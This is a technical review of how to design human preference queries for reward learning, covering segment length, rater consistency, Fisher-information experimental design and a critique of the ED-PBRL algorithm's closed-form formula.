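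Bobu and colleagues let people teach a missing feature directly. In their example, a robot carrying a mug has no feature for its distance from a laptop, although that distance matters. The person places the arm above the laptop, where the feature's value is highest, and guides it away. Every earlier state on this path should have at least as high a feature value as every later one, so ten recorded states provide 45 ordered pairs. After learning the feature, the robot needs less data to learn the reward and generalises better than a network trained on raw states, although the results were less clear when novices taught noisy features in simulation. The method teaches features of single states, so it would not reveal a clash between events that happen at different times.

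A neural network that takes the whole sequence as input can learn such interactions without a researcher having to specify them. It can output a score for the clip, or a reward for each step that depends on everything before it. The log-likelihood then usually has several peaks, and the information in a question depends on the network's current weights, so a researcher can't use a fixed formula to choose all the questions in advance. With few answers, the network may also fit an interaction in a way that doesn't generalize to new clips.

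These remedies need more answers, so it makes sense to test additivity first. The simplest test is to have users make the same comparison in two contexts. For example, they choose between haze and drizzle with moonlight in both prompts, and then with low sun in both. If the features are additive, the log-odds are equal in both contexts. With 100 answers to each question and choices near 50/50, the standard error of the difference is about 0.28, which is small enough to detect the clash of 3 above easily. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 would take about 800 answers per question, which would reduce the standard error to 0.1.

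Bewley and Lecue's procedure could be used for a broader test of additivity. They first estimate a score for each complete trajectory directly from the comparisons, without assuming that the scores are additive. They then predict those scores from the number of steps each trajectory spends in different regions of the state space, and split regions further where the fit is poor. If large errors remain after many splits, and the trajectory scores themselves are precise, the additivity assumption is a likely cause. Precise scores require each trajectory to appear in several comparisons, which takes a lot of time when clips are long.

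Testing predictions on held-out answers takes less effort, but the choice of answers to hold out matters. In the example without the plain prompt, weights of −2 would predict every held-out answer as well as possible and still be wrong about the missing prompt. A test for additivity should therefore hold out whole combinations of phrases, or fit the model to short prefixes and predict choices between longer ones. Accuracy alone is also hard to interpret. Schacht and colleagues' fitted models picked the same image as GPT-4.1-mini in about 60% of held-out questions, compared with 25% for guessing, but the other 40% could come from erratic answers, too little data or features that don't fit. Repeating some questions would show how consistent the answers are, and therefore how much of the 40% any model could remove.

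## How long the compared pieces should be

Two half-second clips of a robot walking may differ too little to judge and give too little context to understand. Longer clips let small differences add up and make it clearer what the robot is doing. But if one robot consistently does better than the other, long enough clips make the answer obvious, so the comparison provides little information. Long clips also take more time to watch, and a person's answer doesn't show which moment decided it.

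### A gap that grows with every step

Suppose one trajectory is better than another by the same amount g at every step, and we want to estimate g. Two pieces of L steps have a score gap of x = gL, so the person picks the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The Fisher information about g in one answer is

L²p(1 − p) = x²p(1 − p)/g².

Since g is fixed, the best length is the one that maximises x²p(1 − p). The logarithm of p(1 − p) has slope 1 − 2p, so setting the slope of log(x²p(1 − p)) to zero gives

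2/x = 2p − 1.

The solution is a gap of 2.40, where the person picks the better piece 92% of the time. If the limit is viewing time rather than the number of questions, we divide the information by L, which gives xp(1 − p)/g. The condition becomes 1/x = 2p − 1, and the best gap is 1.54, where the person picks the better piece 82% of the time.

The table shows the information at different lengths for g = 0.1, as a share of the highest possible value.

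| Steps per piece | Chance of the better piece | Information per question | Information per step viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 5 | 62% | 13% | 52% |
| 15 | 82% | 76% | 100% |
| 24 | 92% | 100% | 82% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 38% | 15% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 1% | 0.2% |

People also need a moment to take in each new pair. If that takes as long as watching ten more steps, the best length is about 19 steps. Careless answers make saturation worse, which is a reason to use shorter pieces. If one answer in ten is random, the best gap falls to about 2.0 when counting per question and 1.35 when counting per step viewed.

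### More than one unknown

These optima apply only when every step differs in the same known direction and the size of the difference is the only unknown. Suppose instead that two clips differ in speed at the first step and in smoothness at the second, and that each difference is worth 0.8. Comparing the two-step clips once, with a total gap of 1.6, gives 0.14 units of information about the combined value but none about how it divides between speed and smoothness. Two single-step comparisons take the same viewing time and give only 0.11 units about the combined value, but they also provide information about the separate values of speed and smoothness.

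As with prefixes, longer pieces have no advantage per step viewed if the step differences are independent with mean zero. In that case, saturation makes them worse than short ones. Longer pieces therefore save viewing time only if one trajectory tends to stay ahead.

### Ratings of equal segments

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) studied how segment length affects an agent that learns from ratings in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. They cut each episode of H steps into m equal segments, and the agent receives one rating per segment. Each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max, and R is the segment's total reward. With binary feedback, the rating is a thumbs up with probability 1/(1 + exp(−R)) and otherwise a thumbs down. With summed feedback, the agent receives R plus random noise from each step. They measure performance by learning regret, which is how much less reward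 the agent earns while learning than the best policy would.

For binary feedback, their algorithm estimates the rewards by regularised maximum likelihood and adds random noise to the estimate, with more noise where the estimate is less certain. It then follows the best policy for the noisy rewards, which makes it try actions it knows little about. Their upper bound on its learning regret contains the factor exp(H r_max/(2m)). They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. For any c between 0 and ½, there are tasks on which the learning regret over K episodes is at least of order

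exp((½ − c) H r_max/m) · √(|S||A|mK),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This lower bound applies only once K passes a threshold that itself grows exponentially with H r_max/m.

For H = 20 and r_max = 1, the factors are:

| Segments m | Steps per segment | exp(H r_max/(2m)) | Multiplied by √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.4 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

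The hard tasks behind the lower bound closely resemble the scalar case. In each, good behaviour earns r_max at every step and bad behaviour earns slightly less. The m ratings of one episode together carry information proportional to m(H/m)²p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a segment with total reward H r_max/m gets a thumbs up. For a fixed H, this is the formula for information per step viewed, so it peaks when H r_max/m is about 1.54, which is about 13 segments in the example. Cutting the episode into single steps makes the segments slightly too short, but loses only about 12% of the information.

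With summed feedback, the number of segments in an episode hardly matters. A segment of L steps has a squared feature difference proportional to L² and a noise variance proportional to L, so the information it provides is proportional to L. An episode of H steps contains H/L such segments, so its total information is proportional to H whatever the segment length. Du and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on regret over K episodes that both grow like √(HK), with the number of segments, m, appearing only in a logarithm.

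The experiment with binary feedback used a task with nine states, five actions, 100 steps and r_max = 0.5, with between 1 and 100 segments and 30,000 episodes. Regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. Going from 20 segments to one raises the factor exp(H r_max/(2m)) from 3.5 to about 72 billion. The measured regret can't have grown that much, because an agent can lose at most 100 per episode, or 3 million in total. The experiment therefore supports the claim that more segments reduce regret, but it can't confirm exponential growth when there are very few segments. With summed feedback, on a smaller task with 1,000 episodes, regret stayed almost the same for small m and fell slightly for large m.

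### Unequal and adaptive cuts

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to rewards that are linear in known features. It obtains the same exponential factor for binary feedback, with a lower bound that no longer needs the small constant c. It also lets the algorithm look at each finished trajectory and decide where to cut it before receiving any ratings, which may be less wasteful than using equal segments if most of an episode is uneventful.

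In their upper bound, a segment of length ℓ adds a cost of

exp(ℓ r_max) + 2 + exp(−ℓ r_max),

and learning regret depends on the square root of the total. This cost curves upwards, so for a fixed number of segments the total is lowest when all have the same length. With 20 steps and r_max = 1, four segments of five steps cost about 602. One segment of eleven steps and three of three steps cost about 59,900, which makes the square root ten times as large. A single long segment can therefore dominate the bound.

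Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing cuts by the features of the trajectory brings no substantial benefit under the standard analysis, and they leave open whether another analysis would find one. There is some reason to expect that it would, because the bound uses the lowest p(1 − p) that each segment's length allows, as if every step could earn r_max. A long, uneventful stretch of motorway may have a total reward near zero, so a rating of it would not saturate, but the bound treats it as if it would.

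In their experiments, equal cuts did best among partitions into four and into six segments. This doesn't settle the matter, because each run used the same partition in every episode, so the algorithm never adapted its cuts to what had happened.

### From ratings to comparisons

Both papers study ratings of single segments. A rating saturates when the total reward is large, whereas a comparison saturates only when the difference between two totals is large. Suppose a good trajectory earns 20 and a slightly worse one earns 19. The first would miss a thumbs up about two times in a billion, and the second about six times. A person comparing the two would pick the better one 73% of the time, which is close to the most informative range.

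The exponential penalty therefore applies when one piece may be far better than the other, for example when a trained agent is compared with an untrained one, but not when the pieces are similar, as they are in the hard tasks of the lower bound. The rewards of two pieces can differ by up to 2H r_max/m, and using shorter pieces is one way to limit this gap. The result for summed feedback has no direct counterpart for comparisons, because the noise in the softmax model is in the answer and doesn't grow with the number of steps.

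Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analyse segment length for an algorithm that does use comparisons. They assume that people judge by a discounted bootstrapped return, in which the expected future reward can be wrong by up to ν. If people view N steps in total, then with probability 1 − δ the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most

√(L log(2/δ)/N)/(1 − γ) + γ^(L−1)ν.

Longer segments increase the bound's first term, because the same viewing budget covers fewer of them. They reduce the second term, because discounting shrinks the effect of a mistake about what happens after the segment. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ν = 2, the bound is lowest for 23-step segments if people view 10,000 steps in total, but for one-step segments if they view 1,000. The calculation treats the segments' scores as known, so it leaves out saturation and the noise in people's answers.

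Assmus and colleagues tried segments of 5 to 40 steps in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with six viewing budgets. The best length grew with the budget. The simulated raters based their expectations on what happened later in the same run, so these expectations were noisy but right on average. The trend in the best length fits the bound, but the experiment did not include the lasting misjudgement that the ν term describes.

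### Clips watched by people

The most direct evidence on clip length still comes from Christiano and colleagues, who found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. In the scalar case, this happens when the gap is between 1.54 and 2.40, but step differences that partly cancel could have the same effect. Single frames did much worse than clips, and matching the clips' results would have taken significantly more comparisons. That test covered only the robotics tasks and used simulated answers, so the frames did worse because they contained less information, not because people had trouble judging them.

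Christiano and colleagues found that people took a while to understand even short clips, and that for longer clips the time they took to answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length. They therefore aimed for the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held. In the Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

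Researchers still use clips of about this length. *STAIR* (2025) used segments of one and two seconds in its human experiments, though the raters were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well. Knox and colleagues varied the length from 1 to 20 steps in simulations. Longer segments clearly improved reward learning in one experiment, helped less in others and made no visible difference in another. No single length therefore suits every task and preference model.

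Two measurements of rater time come from tasks other than comparing clips. In *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marking events in robot videos took five to six times as long on a minute-long clip as on a ten-second one, so their time was roughly proportional to clip length. The type of question also affects rater time. In *ARM* (2026), annotators labelled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift when they only had to choose among three progress labels, but 100 when they had to mark where each subtask began and ended.

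Asking people which step decided their answer may not make up for using long pieces. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students read long records of failed runs by AI agents and named the step that caused each failure. When two students examined the same run, they named the same step in 40% of cases, and in 38% their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Finding the cause of a failure may be harder than explaining a preference, but the students had the complete record in front of them.

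### Raters whose standards change

Raters may also judge the same behaviour differently as a session goes on. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined scores that 50 people gave continuously while watching an agent learn three games for five or ten minutes each. The same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical moments that were at least 100 time steps apart. Ji and Chen suggest that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to pursue the goal.

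The evidence is plots and selected examples, with no measure of how large the inconsistency is, and the pattern was weaker in the bowling game. Each moment also contained only three images. A rater who saw the agent return to a place it had already searched had good reason to score it lower the second time, even if the images were the same. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore arise because the moments were too short to show what the rater was responding to.

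To address this, Ji and Chen turned the scores into comparisons between moments at most five seconds apart. Each window of ten scores gives 45 pairs, and they counted a pair as a tie if the scores differed by less than 5% of the full range. Performance dropped when they removed either the window or the ties. With the 15 raters who had done best on cognitive tests, the method did better in all three games than a model fitted directly to the scores. With all 50 raters, it did slightly worse than that model in one game.

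If a rater only becomes stricter during a session, both scores in a pair fall equally and the comparison doesn't change. But early and late comparisons will conflict if the rater starts to care about different things. Such conflicts are harder to avoid with long pieces, because collecting the same number of answers takes more time.

Raters can be very consistent when the question is clear. For *StrideWorld* (2026), ten paid assistants judged whether computer-generated scenes behaved consistently, which leaves less room for taste than most preference questions do. When they saw the same side-by-side videos again, they gave the same judgment 95 out of 100 times.

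Repeated questions could also help a researcher choose a length without knowing the reward. If two answers to the same question are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

People agree with their own earlier answers 85% of the time at the best gap per question and 71% at the best gap per step viewed. Agreement of 95% would correspond to a gap of 3.6, so if the gap grows steadily with clip length, the clips would be more than twice as long as the best length per step viewed. But people who remember their first answer will agree with themselves too often, and an average can mislead. If half the questions are obvious and the other half compare nearly identical clips, agreement is about 75%, which looks ideal even though little can be learned from either half.

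## Choosing which partial trajectories to compare

After choosing a segment length, a researcher must still choose which segments to compare. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, addresses this by selecting the questions whose answers are expected to maximize the Fisher information matrix. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course teaches it as the central tool for choosing comparisons.

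One information matrix can be larger than another in some directions and smaller in others, so the designer has to reduce the matrix I to a single number. The usual criteria are:

- D-criterion: maximise det I
- A-criterion: minimise Tr(I⁻¹)
- V-criterion: minimise Tr(V I⁻¹), where V = Σ ccᵀ

Here det is the determinant and Tr is the trace. The D-criterion minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. The A-criterion minimises the sum of the variances of the estimated weights. For the V-criterion, the designer lists the directions c that matter, such as the feature differences between phrases the system must choose from. Since Tr(V I⁻¹) = Σ cᵀI⁻¹c, the criterion is the sum of the variances of the estimated score gaps in those directions.

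### A case where the criteria disagree

Suppose a user has answered 100 questions about phrases that differ by 0.8 in warmth and 100 about phrases that differ by 0.2 in clutter. Under the uniform-choice approximation, each answer adds information equal to a quarter of the squared difference, so the totals are 16 for warmth and 1 for clutter. The system can ask 100 more questions, either about phrases that differ by 1 in warmth or about phrases that differ by 0.2 in clutter.

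| | Now | After 100 warmth questions | After 100 clutter questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on warmth / clutter | 16 / 1 | 41 / 1 | 16 / 2 |
| D: determinant (higher is better) | 16 | 41 | 32 |
| A: sum of variances (lower is better) | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| V: variance of the haze–drizzle gap | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| V: variance of the low sun–moonlight gap | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.040 |

The D-criterion picks the warmth questions because they multiply the information on warmth by 2.6, while the clutter questions only double the information on clutter. The A-criterion picks the clutter questions because nearly all the remaining variance is in the weight on clutter. The V-criterion can pick either, depending on which phrases the designer cares about.

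The A-criterion also depends on the units. If the system measured clutter from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the information on clutter would be a hundred times larger, and the A-criterion would select the warmth questions. The D-criterion would still select the same questions, because the new scale multiplies every determinant by 100.

### How ED-PBRL chooses its questions

A computer can evaluate every possible question when the list is short, but the prompt system has far too many. Schacht and colleagues instead choose K policies that write the prompts. Their algorithm, ED-PBRL, uses four, one for each image on the screen. In each episode, every policy writes a prompt independently, and the user answers one question per step.

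The expected information from T episodes, including the penalty, is

T Σ_h I_h + λ·Id,

where I_h is the expected information from one question at step h. To calculate I_h for state-based feedback, the designer needs to know only how often each policy reaches each state at step h. The *visitation measure* d_q^h(s) gives that probability for policy q and state s. In the prompt system, it is a table of how often the policy picks each phrase. These tables replace the astronomical number of possible trajectories with at most one number for each state, step and policy.

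With the uniform-choice approximation, Schacht and colleagues then derive the closed form

I_h = (1/K) Σ_q S_q − μ̄μ̄ᵀ,

where S_q is the average of φφᵀ over the states that policy q reaches at step h, and μ̄ is the average feature vector over all K policies. With an A-, D- or V-criterion in its usual concave form, this gives a concave function of the visitation measures. A concave function has no false peaks, so a method that keeps climbing will reach the global maximum.

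ED-PBRL climbs with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeats three operations:

1. Calculate how much the criterion would improve if policy q visited each state slightly more often.
2. Treat these numbers as rewards and find the policy that collects the most. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.
3. Mix the new policy's visitation measure into the current one, using the proportion that improves the criterion most.

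After n rounds, the criterion is within 2C/(n + 2) of its maximum, where C depends on how sharply the criterion curves. The reinforcement learning step is trivial in the prompt system because any phrase can follow any other, so the best policy takes the phrase with the highest reward from each list. Schacht and colleagues ran 100 rounds for about 5,000 phrases, which took around ten minutes on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The basic version runs this optimization once, before the user has answered anything. They also describe an adaptive version that updates the choice probabilities and the policies after each batch of answers.

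The algorithm then turns the visitation measures back into policies, samples T prompts from each, collects the user's choices and estimates θ by regularised maximum likelihood. The state in this system records only the step number, so each policy picks its phrases independently at each step, as in the earlier example of tossing a new coin at every step, where prefixes carried 3.5 times as much information as states.

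The closed form is for state comparisons, but the experiments use prefix comparisons. Only the one-quarter theorem connects the two, and it doesn't apply to the system's CLIP features, which aren't additive.

### An option treated as independent of itself

The closed form contains a mistake, and Schacht and colleagues repeat it in the revised version of February 2026. Before averaging, the information in a question about states with features φ₁, …, φ_K is

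(1/K) Σ_q φ_qφ_qᵀ − (1/K²) Σ_{q,q′} φ_qφ_{q′}ᵀ.

To average the double sum, they replace each product φ_qφ_{q′}ᵀ with the product of the two policies' average features, μ_qμ_{q′}ᵀ. This is correct for two different policies, because they write their prompts independently. But the sum also contains K terms with q = q′, in which an option is multiplied by itself. The average of such a term is S_q, which exceeds μ_qμ_qᵀ by the covariance of the features that policy q produces. Call this covariance C_q. The correct average is

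I_h = ((K − 1)/K²) Σ_q C_q + (1/K²) Σ_{i<j} (μ_i − μ_j)(μ_i − μ_j)ᵀ.

The published formula has 1/K in place of (K − 1)/K², so it overstates the spread within policies by a factor of K/(K − 1), which is 2 for two policies and 4/3 for four. The part that measures differences between policies is correct.

Suppose two policies each toss a fair coin to choose between a warm phrase (+1) and a cold one (−1). The published formula gives an information value of ½(1 + 1) − 0 = 1, the most that any question about these phrases could provide. Direct calculation gives an average of ½, because the phrases differ half the time, which gives 2²/4 = 1, and are identical the other half, which gives 0.

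A better design has one policy that always writes the warm phrase and another that always writes the cold one. Its information is 1 by either calculation, so the published formula rates the two designs equally. This happens in general, because the formula can be rewritten as

I_h = Φᵀ(diag(d̄) − d̄d̄ᵀ)Φ,

where d̄ is the average of the K visitation measures and the rows of Φ are the state features. Only the average of the policies matters. Four copies of one policy therefore get the same value as four different policies with the same average.

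Schacht and colleagues' algorithm is likely to produce identical policies, although they conclude that their formula favours a diverse set. They base this conclusion on splitting the formula into the spread within policies and the differences between them, but if the average stays the same, any increase in one part reduces the other by the same amount. As described, the algorithm starts all K policies from the same point, and the formula gives each the same rewards in every round. The policies can separate only if the software breaks ties differently for different policies.

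### What remains of the global optimum

The corrected objective isn't concave in all the policies together. Let two policies write the warm phrase with probabilities a and b. The correct information is the chance that their phrases differ:

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

The information reaches its maximum of 1 when a = 1 and b = 0, or when a = 0 and b = 1. Halfway between these designs, at a = b = ½, each policy's choice is a fair coin toss and the information is ½. A concave function would be at least 1 there, so the information is not concave. The slope at the halfway point is also zero in both directions, so Frank-Wolfe would stop immediately if it started there. The convergence theorem still holds for the published formula, but it guarantees a maximum of the wrong quantity.

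The mistake has a limited effect. For any set of policies, the correct information matrix is at least 1 − 1/K times the published one and never exceeds it. The design that is best by the published formula therefore has a total variance, under the A- or V-criterion, at most K/(K − 1) times the lowest achievable. With four policies, the variance is at most a third above the minimum, and a typical standard error is at most about 15% above it. This bound applies only to state comparisons under the uniform-choice approximation. For prefixes, the guarantee still weakens as the gap between the two kinds of feedback grows.

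The corrected matrix is linear in each policy's visitation measure when the others stay fixed. A designer can therefore improve one policy at a time, and each of these smaller problems is concave. In the example with two policies, starting from a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the best b is 0 and the best a is then 1, so the procedure finds an optimal design in two moves. In larger problems the procedure may stop at a local optimum, so it makes sense to try several starting points.

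### Experiments with simulated users

Schacht and colleagues first tested ED-PBRL on three simulated users, who liked sunny, medieval and technological images respectively. Each user's weights were the CLIP embedding of a descriptive sentence. They ran each test 25 times with 10 to 110 episodes, and measured the angle between the estimated and true weights and how often the estimate picked the wrong prompt from 5,000 pairs. Those prompts used only phrases from the quarter of the vocabulary held out for testing. ED-PBRL had lower errors than random prompts for the sunny user, and the results for the other two were similar. The simulated choices exactly followed the model used for estimation, so this experiment can't show what happens when the features don't fit the user.

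The largest runs used 660 questions and a penalty strength of λ = 100. Since the features have length one, each question adds at most 1 to the trace of the information matrix, so the answers could outweigh the penalty in at most six of the 768 directions. If the design calculation used the same λ, its V-criterion was probably close to Tr(V I), apart from constants. That quantity keeps rising if the system repeatedly asks about the same few directions, so it gives little incentive to explore new ones.

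In another experiment, GPT-4.1-mini replaced the user. Schacht and colleagues trained on 50 episodes for each of ten styles and predicted GPT-4.1-mini's choices in another ten episodes, rotating the test episodes three times.

| Style | ED-PBRL | Random | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk | 81.1% | 52.8% | +28.3 |
| Ancient | 71.7% | 48.9% | +22.8 |
| Watercolour | 61.7% | 39.4% | +22.2 |
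| Futuristic | 77.2% | 57.2% | +20.0 |
| Medieval | 66.7% | 50.6% | +16.1 |
| Sunny | 48.9% | 35.0% | +13.9 |
| Minimalist | 53.9% | 45.6% | +8.3 |
| Noir | 47.2% | 51.7% | −4.4 |
| Landscape | 51.1% | 61.7% | −10.6 |
| Forest | 45.0% | 67.8% | −22.8 |
| Average | 60.4% | 51.1% | +9.4 |

ED-PBRL does better on average, but its advantage varies widely between styles. If the ten styles are a random sample of what users might want, a 95% interval for the average advantage runs from about −3 to 21 points. The loss on forest images is too large to be explained by chance variation in the test questions alone. Each accuracy comes from 180 choices, so the standard error of a difference would be about 5 points if those choices were independent. The loss could still depend on which phrases appeared in the training episodes.

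ED-PBRL's accuracy stayed near 60% even with ten training episodes, while random selection did worse with less data. Taken at face value, ten well-chosen episodes were better than 50 random ones. That would match the Stanford course's claim that good questions can cut annotation costs by 80%.

However, the comparison may not be fair. The appendix describes 60 episodes for each combination of style and method, with the test episodes taken from those 60. Schacht and colleagues therefore appear to have tested the ED-PBRL estimate on questions chosen by ED-PBRL and the random estimate on random questions. If ED-PBRL shows images that differ more, the choices are easier to predict, and its measured accuracy would be higher even if both methods had learned the preferences equally well. Testing both estimates on the same questions would remove this problem.

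*Efficient Generative Models Personalization via Optimal Experimental Design*, an earlier workshop version by Schacht, Mutny and colleagues, claimed that the method needs "substantially fewer" questions than random selection. The 2026 abstract claims only that it needs fewer, which fits the evidence better.

### Writing prompts with GPT-2

Schacht and colleagues also built a version without a fixed vocabulary. Four copies of MagicPrompt, a small GPT-2 language model trained on 80,000 image prompts, each write eight words. The system embeds every unfinished prompt with CLIP and calculates the log determinant of the resulting information matrix. It then makes the models more likely to write prompts that gave above-average values.

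This version calculates the information from actual sets of prefixes instead of from averages over visitation measures, so it doesn't need additive features and avoids the mistake in the closed form. It still relies on the uniform-choice approximation, and its objective isn't concave, so training may stop at a local optimum.

Over 200 rounds of training, the determinant increased and the four models began to write different kinds of prompts. The average cosine similarity between prompts from different models was 0.140, compared with 0.185 for the untrained models. Schacht and colleagues did not report whether the more varied prompts led to better estimates of people's preferences.

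### What is missing from the experiments

The only human evidence is an illustration with one participant, who wanted green images of forests and landscapes. Schacht and colleagues show the images that each learned model ranked highest for four new subjects, including a novice boxer and a half-open window, but don't measure how much the participant liked those images. Forest and landscape were also the styles on which ED-PBRL did worst with GPT-4.1-mini. A proper trial would need enough people to measure how many questions each method saves and how consistently people answer.

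The researchers also didn't measure how far the embedding of an unfinished prompt is from the sum of its phrase embeddings. They could do this without human answers by embedding a few thousand random prompts and comparing the differences between their embeddings with the differences that additivity predicts. They could also calculate the prefix information of the prompts that ED-PBRL chose and of random ones, to test directly whether a design for state comparisons helps with prefixes. They compared ED-PBRL only with random selection, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the Frank-Wolfe procedure is better than a simpler way of choosing varied prompts.

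### Choosing from trajectories that already exist

A simpler approach is to generate many trajectories first and then choose which ones to show. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) does this for an agent that asks for comparisons of complete trajectories while it learns a task. The agent estimates the reward, adds random noise in the directions where it is uncertain, and trains a policy on the noisy reward. It pairs a trajectory from this policy with one from a reference policy and stores the pair without immediately asking for a preference.

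The agent collects pairs until answers to all of them would increase the determinant of the information matrix by a chosen factor. A greedy procedure then repeatedly adds the pair that would increase the determinant most to the list of questions. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that asking about every pair once would give. One person can answer the batch in any order, or several people can share it.

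The greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible log-determinant. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also bound the learning regret of the whole algorithm. Ignoring logarithms, the bound grows like √(κd³T), where T is now the number of rounds, d is the number of features and κ is 1/(p(1 − p)) at the largest possible score gap. If the weights and step features have length at most 1 and γ = 0.9, this gap is 20 and √κ is about 22,000. The design matrix leaves out the factor p(1 − p), much like the uniform-choice approximation, and κ accounts for the worst-case effect of saturation.

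In the worst case, any algorithm with learning regret of order √T needs a number of questions proportional to T, so choosing questions well can't always reduce the number needed. It did in the experiment, where Schlaginhaufen and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart. Of the three versions they tested, the one with optimal design reached the highest reward and asked significantly fewer questions. The answers came from the task's true reward function, and they acknowledge that the method still needs tests on harder tasks with human answers.

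The greedy step needs only a feature vector for each option, so it could also work in the prompt system. One could generate several thousand sets of four random prompts, embed all their prefixes, and pick the sets that increase the determinant most. This would require neither additive features nor the faulty closed form. It could not do better than the best of the random candidates, but ED-PBRL has not yet been shown to do better than that either.

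### Asking only what affects the decision

Accurate weights aren't always necessary for a good decision. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) choose questions that help distinguish between policies that could still be optimal. For example, if the two best remaining prompts differ only in warmth, the user doesn't need to answer more questions about clutter. In the earlier table, this corresponds to a V-criterion with a single direction, the feature difference between the two prompts.

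This can greatly reduce the number of answers needed, but the set of plausible policies changes as answers come in, so the system has to find new candidates between batches. That may mean solving the task again, whereas the basic version of ED-PBRL can prepare every question in advance. The learned reward may also be inaccurate outside the current decision, so a user who later wants a different kind of image might have to answer questions about clutter after all.

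Most research on choosing comparisons for language models still aims at an accurate reward. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) observes that existing objectives for selecting them mainly concern learning preferences or reward models, although developers' goal is to train a good policy.

### Selecting comparisons for language models

A common method for language models is uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs of answers on which the reward model is least confident, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains. This can waste questions on nearly identical answers. If a feature has a weight of 1.6, comparing two answers that differ by 0.1 in that feature provides only 0.0025 of information. Comparing two that differ by 1 provides 0.14, more than 50 times as much, although the result is easier to predict.

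*Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses the D-criterion instead. It treats the last layer of the reward model as a linear model, with the previous layer's outputs as its features. A pair scores well if its features differ in a direction that earlier comparisons gave little information about and its result isn't too predictable. Unlike ED-PBRL, this method uses estimated choice probabilities, so it can take saturation into account. However, poor early estimates can lead to poor questions.

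Retraining a neural network on new answers changes its features, so an information matrix calculated with the old features may no longer describe what the network has learned. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models. It also notes that the value of a question can depend on who answers it, and describes a method that uses the D-criterion to choose conversations and annotators together.

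| | ED-PBRL | Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | *Reviving The Classics* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it chooses | policies that create the options | pairs of existing trajectories | pairs of language-model answers |
| Main computation | one design calculation before the first question | training a policy in every round | comparing information on last-layer features |
| Guarantee | for state comparisons, variance at most K/(K − 1) times the lowest, after the correction above | bound on learning regret; 63% of the best log-determinant | large-sample accuracy of a linear model with fixed features |
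| Main assumptions | known transitions, uniform choices, additive features | linear reward, softmax choices, a solver that nearly solves each task | features that stay fixed while the last layer learns |

Instead of using Fisher information, *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo et al., 2026) selects robot behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce, so that people's answers concern what the robot is doing now. Heo et al. found that this can make the guidance too narrow and cause the reward model to overfit to early answers, so their system resets the reward model from time to time. It did better than earlier methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. Fisher information favours questions about poorly known directions, which protects against this narrowness, but it may also use people's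 time on behaviour that the robot will never show again.
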